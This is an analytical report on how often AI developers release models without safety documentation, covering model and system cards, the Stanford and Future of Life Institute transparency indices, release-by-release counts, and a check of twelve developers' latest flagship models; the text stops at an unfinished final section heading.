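# AI models released without safety documentation: frequency, causes, and the effect of commitments and laws

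## What safety documentation is and how its absence is counted

Safety documentation is what an AI developer publishes about a model's risks: what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what the tests found and which safeguards are in place. Developers usually publish it on the day the model becomes available, as a PDF or web page alongside the announcement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes publishing pre-release test results in this way as common practice.

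Some capable models have a quiet release, meaning they come out with no safety documentation of their own or weeks before it is published. The measured rate of quiet releases depends on what counts as a document and when it must appear. Two careful people can look at the same ten launches and arrive at rates of 20% and 50%, without either making a mistake, because they apply different criteria.

### The documents and what is in them

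The oldest of these documents is the model card, which gives a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and covers the model as customers use it, including filters, monitoring and other safeguards. It usually includes the safety test results.

In practice, the distinction between model cards and system cards is unclear. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes better system cards, finds that most existing ones focus on the underlying model and leave out the parts around it, such as access controls, logging and limits on how many requests a user can send. Some developers put the same material in a technical paper instead. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems (those among the most capable of their time), including papers on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3 as well as documents with "card" in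 the title. Anyone counting safety documentation therefore has to search by content, because a search for the words "system card" will miss some of it.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of company-wide rules for which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe the typical rule as an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological or chemical weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. In the version of OpenAI's framework that they summarise, a model with "High" capability requires security controls and safeguards, and at "Critical" the company is to halt further development until stricter standards are in place. To find out how close a given model came to either threshold, a reader needs its system card or a risk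 report. In a risk report, which may cover several models, the developer uses test results and safeguards to argue how much danger remains.

Usage policies list what users may not do with a model, and developers commonly publish them with new releases. A usage policy counts as safety documentation in the broad sense, but it contains no test results, so a release with no other documentation gives readers no evidence about the model's safety. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, adds another type of document, the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it deploys such a model.

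### From a two-page form to a 30,000-word report

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they posted in October 2018 and presented at a conference the following January. They were concerned with commercial systems that worked badly for some groups of people, rather than with catastrophic risk. One example was face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT. Such errors came to light only after the products were in use. Buyers could not learn of them beforehand because any documentation that came with a model included very little about performance.

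"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a one-to-two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important section was the quantitative analyses, where a developer breaks error rates down by group and by combinations of groups. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the system wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

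They also intended the cards for many kinds of reader. A software developer could use a card to design a product around a model's weak points, and an organisation could use it to decide whether to adopt the model. Policymakers could learn how a system might fail, and people affected by a model's decisions could use the card to seek a remedy. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Mitchell, describe a similar recent case in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (2026). Online platforms had long relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers to spot previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier with a card that included evaluation details. The group argues that this gave people in the field, for the first time, the information they need to use such a tool as effectively as possible and to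 improve it.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original model card template predates today's general-purpose models and, although it has a section on ethics, has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Developers of frontier models have since filled that gap in their own ways, and at length. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards with their supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, far longer than the brief document Mitchell and colleagues had intended.

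The cards' length has not made them easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some were mostly capability scores, while others gave far more room to safety tests or deployment decisions. The number of quantitative tests ranged from a handful to dozens. Even when two developers ran the same benchmark, they often ran it under different conditions. The presence of a card is therefore a fairly crude indication of how well a release was documented, and the first question about any count is how much a document had to contain to be included.

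### Kinds of absence

The simplest case is a model that never gets a safety document. A similar case is a model whose document appears days, weeks or months after people can use it. Lateness matters more for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't restrict copies people already have if the document reveals a problem. The developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers.

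Variants of a model are a harder case. Developers often sell a smaller, faster or further-trained version of a model and point to the original model's card as its documentation. This is arguably reasonable, since the two share most of their training and many results will probably carry over. But results can differ substantially between versions. In an early example, Mitchell and colleagues compared the first and fifth versions of a classifier that rates online comments for toxicity. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly across such terms. They concluded that developers should update the card with each new release. If a variant has had extra training or has different safeguards, the original's card describes a slightly different system.

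Some documents exist but lack what readers most need. Many model cards have no results from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Often they have hardly any safety results at all. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. More than 90% of them described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but while they frequently mentioned safety evaluation, they gave little detail about it. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the safety sections of such cards often consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone tested for it.

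Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in a standard form using what developers had published. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they had 11 capability benchmarks to enter and nothing under safety. For a small OLMo model, they found one safety score and no outside risk assessment. Both models would pass if a count required only that documentation exist, but would fail if it required dangerous-capability results.

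The last and least visible kind of absence occurs when a developer changes a published document without notice, by removing a test result or softening a promise. Detecting such a change requires comparing dated copies. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes a "living" system card that would help. Like a software changelog, it would have a separate entry for each update and each repaired hazard. Until developers keep such records, any published rate of silent changes is a minimum.

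### How the definition sets the rate

Suppose developers release ten models in a year. Five have a card on launch day, two get one within a month, one is a variant covered only by its base model's card, and two never get one.

On launch day, five of the ten models (the two late models, the variant and the two undocumented models) lack a card of their own, so the rate is 50%. By the end of the year, the late cards have been published and only the variant and the two undocumented models still lack their own, so the rate is 30%. If the base model's card counts for the variant, only the two undocumented models remain, and the rate falls to 20%.

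All three figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The 50% is relevant to whether a customer could have read about the risks before using the model. The 20% is closer to a measure of how often developers leave the public with no safety documentation at all. Because these figures measure different things, a gap between one study's 50% and another's 20% does not show that practice has improved or that one country's developers behave better than another's.

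The date of the count also affects the result. Someone who checks the ten models a week after the last launch may record a late card as missing, so recent releases will tend to look worse than older ones only because their developers have had less time to publish them.

A real count has the same feature. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had the result at or before launch. Another 13 had some safety disclosure but no result tied to the model, and the remaining 813 had no safety disclosure. Counting only results published by launch cuts the number of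 models with results by more than two thirds, but it raises the share without results only from 96.4% to 98.9%, so most of these models lack published safety tests under either rule.

### Which models belong in the count

The rate of absence also depends on which models are counted. Nobody expects a 30,000-word system card for a small model that transcribes speech, so a count that includes every such model will produce a high rate that is a poor measure of severe risk. The SemiAnalysis total averages about 95 releases per company, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has launched. Part of the difference depends on whether a model released in eight sizes on the same day counts as one release or eight.

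Most people who worry about severe harm would count only frontier models, but there is no agreed boundary for the frontier. One option is to use computing power, as SB 53 does with its threshold of more than 10^26 training operations. This number is fixed, but outsiders often have to estimate whether a model exceeds it. Another option is to rank models by test scores, which tracks capability more directly, but then the boundary moves every few months. Near-frontier models, which are some months behind the best, arguably belong in the count too, because a capability that was dangerous enough to test for does not become harmless when a stronger model comes out.

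Suppose four of the ten invented releases are frontier models and all four had a card on launch day.

| Definition of absence (invented data) | All ten releases | Four frontier models | Other six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card of its own at launch | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| Never gets a card of its own | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Nothing applicable at all | 20% | 0% | 33% |

In the same year, every frontier model had its documentation on time but five in six of the other models did not, so the result depends on which models are counted. Anyone counting needs to choose the list of models before checking which have cards, because choosing it afterward can produce almost any number in the table.

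### No document found, and no testing done

A developer may have tested a model even if no card can be found. The searcher may have overlooked an existing document. Dhar and colleagues note that evaluation results, when developers disclose them, may be scattered across several places or be behind outdated links. The developer may also have written the document but shown it only to a regulator or an industry group. Or it may have run the tests and written up nothing for outsiders, a possibility that China Economic Review raises about the 813 Chinese releases with no disclosure.

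A missing safety document is some evidence of thin testing or unwelcome findings, because a company with reassuring results has a reason to publish them, if only because customers like to see them. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge and surely varies with the developer's habits. Without the document, outsiders also cannot check the developer's work. That is a loss in itself, given that Bengio and colleagues find policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well their safeguards work.

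A published card also does not prove that the tests were good. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully each one covered nine items, including methods, limitations and the evaluators' access to the model, but they did not judge the tests themselves. Under their rules, a developer that stated that its evaluation had not been reviewed, and justified this, would earn full marks for that item. The average score was 0.86, and four documents from Google DeepMind alone ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. Because those four appeared in under a year, the spread seems more likely to come from differences in how the company's teams wrote up their work than from changes in the quality of its testing. Mitchell and colleagues had warned at the outset that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and they recommended outside audits alongside it.

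## How developers score in transparency indices

Several groups outside the AI industry publish indices that score developers on a list of questions, using answers the groups look up or request from each company. Two of these indices bear directly on safety documentation. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practices as a whole. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a newer index with a similar name, but it measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a developer could rank first without publishing anything about safety.

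### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens after release, including usage policies and monitoring.

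The team asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their flagship model as of May 2025. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six others (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team wrote the reports itself from public material, with help from an AI search agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the scores by 9.7 points on average.

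IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs came third with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

These totals are a poor measure of safety documentation. IBM beat Anthropic by 49 points, but at least 31 of those came from the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, where IBM earned all 34 points and Anthropic no more than three. It is useful to know how much water a company used in training, but that doesn't help a reader judge whether the model could assist with a biological weapon. Ten indicators are more closely related to that question, five on risks and five on the safeguards built into the model. On those ten, IBM earned nine points,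 Anthropic and OpenAI seven each, and Writer, which ranked second overall, only four.

One indicator comes very close to measuring whether a company released a model without safety documentation. To earn the point, a developer had to evaluate the model's risks before release and publish the results at release. Only four of the 13 developers did: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. All but Midjourney met the same requirement for capabilities, so most companies can evidently publish results by launch day when they want to. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat the two differently because capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

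Disclosure varied across other safety indicators. Of the 13 companies, seven published thresholds for unacceptable risk, five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. All 13 told users which uses they permit and prohibit.

### Where the 17-point fall came from

The average score fell by almost a third, from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, mostly for a reason other than companies disclosing less.

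Wan and colleagues do not divide the fall by cause, but their scores allow a rough calculation. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11 points come from the change in which companies the team scored. The five companies that left the index had averaged in the low 60s, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

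Even the six points are hard to interpret, because the indicators also changed. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were adapted from old ones, often with stricter requirements. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for. In addition, Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own both times, the average fell by only about two points, but some individual scores changed much more. Within this group, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

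Some of the decline is real, since the team found companies that had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024, but it did not name a provider in 2025. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described in some detail how it enforced its usage policy, but it gave much less detail in the card for its later model o3. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list, and no technical report, for Llama 4. Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024.

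The share of companies taking part has also fallen. According to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The team contacted a larger and somewhat different group in 2025, so this comparison has the same weakness as the averages.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

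Institute staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies. A panel of seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

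Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Meta received a D+ (1.32), and the Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each received a D-. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

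Much of what goes into these overall grades is unrelated to documentation. For instance, xAI received an F in current harms partly because people had made abusive images with its chatbot, Grok. Even the information-sharing domain mostly covers other things, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, which voluntary codes it has signed and how it lobbies on AI laws. The institute considers published safety tests under risk assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

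### Published dangerous-capability evaluations

To inform the risk assessment grades, Future of Life Institute staff compiled a table of what each developer had published about dangerous-capability evaluations of its flagship model. This table is probably more useful than the grades for studying releases without safety documentation. It covers five kinds of risk, and the simplified version below shows only whether the developer reported an evaluation for each.

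| Developer and model | Biological and chemical | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Deception and misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
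| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | Capability score only | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

Five companies published results in at least three areas, and the other four published almost nothing. Z.ai said it had run its final safety evaluations on the version it released, but gave no details of them. It also reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but presented this as evidence of the model's ability rather than as part of a risk assessment.

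A "yes" can cover quite different disclosures. Meta reported that Muse Spark, without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". xAI published benchmark scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level, so its card doesn't show which score would have concerned the company. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for more details, and the institute considered both documents.

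None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its model in the table. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people carry out a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without the model's help. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version, but relied on other evaluations for Opus 4.7.

The Future of Life Institute compiled a similar table in November 2025, covering eight companies and four of the five areas. Meta has improved the most since then. For Llama 4, it said it had tested whether the model could help attackers use chemical or biological weapons, but gave no methods or results. It described its cyber tests briefly and did not mention automated research or deception. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had given no details of dangerous-capability evaluations at the time of either table, although each released a new flagship model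 between the two.

The two indices differ on at least one model. Wan and colleagues did not give Google the point for publishing risk evaluations at release, yet the institute's November table lists results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in all four areas. This is probably because the Stanford indicator requires publication at release and the institute's does not.

### American, Chinese and European developers

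The table below compares the scores from both indices. The risks and safeguards column gives each company's points on the ten Stanford indicators that bear most directly on safety documentation. A dash means that the index did not cover the company.

| Developer | Country | Stanford total (of 100) | Stanford risks and safeguards (of 10) | Safety Index overall | Safety Index risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
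| IBM | US | 95 | 9 | – | – |
| Writer | US | 72 | 4 | – | – |
| Anthropic | US | 46 | 7 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | US | 41 | 3 | C | C+ |
| Amazon | US | 39 | 5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | US | 35 | 7 | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | 31 | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | US | 14 | 0 | F | D- |
| Midjourney | US | 14 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 2 | F | F |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | 0 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | – | – | D- | F |
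| Mistral | France | 18 | 1 | F | F |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | 6 | – | – |

On the Stanford index, the nine American companies averaged 43 and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. Without IBM, the American average drops to 36.5. The gap between the countries is much smaller than the 81-point gap between IBM and xAI, both American, and China's DeepSeek scored higher than Meta.

The risk assessment grades divide more sharply by region. Every Chinese and European company received an F, while every American company received a D- or better. One American, one Chinese and one European company failed overall, so the institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. That seems right for safety practices in general, but American companies are clearly ahead on published safety tests in this small sample. Mistral is the only European company in either index, so its scores are weak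 evidence about European developers as a group.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers searched and what they asked. Wan and colleagues say they may have missed material that is hard to find through English-language searches, although a Chinese speaker ran extra searches for DeepSeek and Alibaba. They also note that the indicators may reflect Western assumptions, and that Chinese companies may have other ways of working with their government on oversight. For a similar reason, the institute gave its panel a summary of Chinese regulation. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, so a company could comply fully with national law and still have nothing to report under risk assessment.

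Open-weight developers average 50 on the Stanford index, against about 35 for closed ones. That lead depends on IBM and AI21 Labs, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average about 30. Some companies that release their models' weights are evidently also more open about how they built the models, but the lead nearly disappears on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, where open-weight developers average 3.6 points and closed ones 3.4.

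### What the scores leave out

Both indices depend on weighting choices that reasonable people could make differently. Wan and colleagues give every indicator one point, so disclosing the energy used in training counts as much as publishing a risk evaluation. The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally, so risk assessment makes up a sixth of the overall grade. These weights affect the ranking, since xAI scored above Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment but finished below both overall. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions.

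Companies that cooperate with the researchers tend to score higher. Five of the nine companies in the Safety Index answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and those five took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, and the answers give the panel evidence it lacks for other companies. Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not answer, so even a small advantage from answering could account for the gap.

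On the Stanford index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. One reason is that companies get credit for previously unpublished information they include in their reports. Another is that companies willing to write a report may be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators where a report should make little difference, because a company can earn the point only by having released something publicly, such as the model's weights or a log of changes. Companies with their own reports still did better, averaging 4.6 of the six points against 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the one in total scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

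A good score does not guarantee that a user could find the information that earned it in the system card, because the company may have first disclosed that information in a researcher's questionnaire. Wan and colleagues publish the reports, so the information does become public, but this may happen months after launch, in a place where few customers would look.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, which is a more basic problem. An F for risk assessment, like a missing document, is also better evidence that a company disclosed little than that it tested little.

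Both indices judge a company's disclosures about safety tests mainly by one flagship model, so the scores can become outdated quickly. Wan and colleagues scored xAI on Grok 3 and gave it none of the ten points for risks and safeguards. By November 2025, the institute could list test results for its successor, Grok 4, in three risk areas. The focus on flagships probably also favors companies that document them carefully and give less attention to their other models. A developer could publish a thorough system card for its best-known model, then release several smaller or updated versions without one, and lose no points on either index's questions about safety tests.

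## Release-by-release counts of published documents

Measuring how often AI models are released without documentation requires counting individual releases, because an index that covers one flagship model per company leaves out the rest. SemiAnalysis has done this for 857 models, all of them Chinese. There is also a large count across countries for a related subject, the effects of AI on society.

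### What developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers published with model releases from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. They searched each developer's website by hand for technical reports, model cards, system cards, blog posts and press releases. They scored each release on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content.

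The team scored each release from 0 to 3 on each topic. A release got 0 if the developer reported nothing, and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the company checks for a problem. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. For environmental and financial costs, the team adapted the scale to credit figures on hardware and resource use.

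Developers averaged about 0.55 on this scale across all 186 releases, roughly halfway between no mention and a vague one. This figure weights the study's quarterly averages by the number of releases. Reuel and colleagues give developers a higher average of 0.72, apparently because they include material published after release. They compare that 0.72 with 2.62 for evaluations by outside researchers, but much of the gap probably comes from how they found the outside work. They searched for papers and leaderboards on each topic, so nearly everything they found reported something on it, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out.

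The yearly averages below come from the same weighting.

| Topic | 2022 (17 releases) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, first three quarters (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Financial costs | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
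| Data and moderation labour | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All seven topics | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Developers wrote most about sensitive content, such as toxic text, and least about the people who label data and moderate content. Only about 12% of their reports mentioned this work.

The overall score fell by about 0.31 points between 2022 and 2025, and lower scores for reporting on environmental costs account for nearly two thirds of the fall. Reporting on bias also declined after 2023. Reporting on sensitive content barely changed until a small drop in 2025, and privacy scores rose slightly over the period. The overall decline therefore came mostly from developers no longer publishing energy and carbon figures, not from a general drop in reporting on harmful outputs.

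Averages over shorter periods are too noisy to support strong conclusions. The average fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 (22 releases), then rose to 0.66 in the third (11 releases). With so few releases, three or four unusually thorough reports can reverse the trend.

Comparing models from the same company is more convincing, because the result doesn't depend on which developers happened to release models that year. Google earned full marks on five of the seven topics for PaLM 2 in May 2023, but only one point for Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, for a vague mention of sensitive content. Meta earned full marks on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but no more than one point for any later Llama model in the study. It still earned full marks on environmental costs for Llama 4, so the decline in carbon reporting was not universal.

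The ranking of developers is quite different from the one for published dangerous-capability tests. Meta (1.18) and Google (1.17) scored well above OpenAI (0.74) and Anthropic (0.51), and DeepSeek (0.77) scored slightly above OpenAI. AI21 Labs, which came third on Stanford's index, tied with Z.ai at 0.29. The rankings differ partly because Reuel and colleagues did not score tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also excluded reports by outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because those mainly concern such risks. Anthropic received no points for environmental impact or moderation labour, which lowered its average but is unrelated to whether it tested a model for weapons risk.

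The study is good evidence that published reports often omit entire subjects. It is weaker evidence about the quality of evaluations, because the team checked whether developers reported an evaluation and in how much detail, but not whether it was sound. The study also can't show how often developers release frontier models without dangerous-capability results, because finding that rate requires looking up particular models.

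### The latest flagship from each of twelve developers

One way to count published documents is to check whether each large developer's newest flagship model, as of December 5, 2026, has safety documentation. The four American companies below are the ones whose own release pages show whether it does.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. One system card covers both and was available by November 11, when Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), including the parts on biological threats, cyberattacks and autonomy.

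Some of the biological results came from an exercise in which participants used the model on difficult research problems. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic reported that the model often overestimated how new an idea was. These count as full dangerous-capability results because they show both what the model contributed and where it fell short.

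OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated the same day, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. The card covers both models but distinguishes between them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High for self-improvement.

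Whether Google published safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon on time depends on which date counts as the release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on September 30 as "rolling out soon", and a second post of the same title by Kavukcuoglu (2026) opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13. Two hours later Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by Dragan and Popa (2026). The full document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is dated October 2026, with no day given. In it, Google assesses the model against its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The documentation was about two weeks late if the announcement counts as the release, but probably on time if public access does. Public access seems the better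 measure, since the reason to want documentation at release is that people can then use the model.

Meta is the unclear case because the search found no system card or risk report for Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on October 12, and developers could use Muse Wonder the same day. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the company's safeguards for the models a day later, which is useful but does not replace test results. Meta did publish dangerous-capability results for the earlier Muse Spark, so it is at least as likely that the search missed a document as that Meta never wrote one.

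In the table, "not found" means a search found no document, and "not checked" means nobody searched for one. The last column comes from the 2025 Stanford index.

| Developer | Latest flagship | Launch (2026) | Safety document and date | Dangerous-capability results | Company usage policy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | System card, by November 11 | Yes | Yes |
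| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | System card, November 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | Safety and security report, October | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | Not found | Not found | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
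| Mistral | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Alibaba | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Moonshot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| MiniMax | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

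Three of the twelve flagships have a safety document with dangerous-capability results. No such document was found for one, and the other eight have not been checked, so the true total could be anywhere from three to twelve. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 table suggests a maximum of eight, if Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still publish no detailed results of this kind. That they still don't is a guess, since Meta's improvement between Llama 4 and Muse Spark shows that a company's practice can change within a year.

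Some kind of document exists for recent models from four of the unchecked developers. Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a collection of 28 trading cards, each summarising what a developer disclosed about a model. It includes xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both dated August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July and Mistral's Le Chaton Fat from June. Inclusion doesn't show that the developer tested for severe risks. The collection also can't show how often documents are missing, because Free Systems started from models that had something to summarise. It has no cards for Amazon, Alibaba, Z.ai or MiniMax, but that may only reflect which models Free Systems picked.

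The usage policy column does little to distinguish the developers. Nine of the twelve had a policy in 2025, and the other three weren't in the index. A company-wide policy very likely applies to a new model the company hosts itself, but the column doesn't show that for any particular flagship.

Even a complete version of the table would be of limited use. It would contain only twelve models, so changing one cell would move the rate by more than eight percentage points. It would also weight every developer equally, regardless of how many models it releases or how many people use them. Free Systems lists seven Anthropic models dated between April and September 2026, but none of them would appear in a table of latest flagships. The table would also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and replaced it as its flagship 75 days later.

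The restriction to flagship models matters most, as it does for the indices. Developers have the strongest reasons to document flagships because customers, journalists and regulators look at them first. Most of the disputed American cases concern a variant, a preview or a late card. The three confirmed documents are best understood as showing what leading companies do for their most visible product.

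### Why page counts mislead

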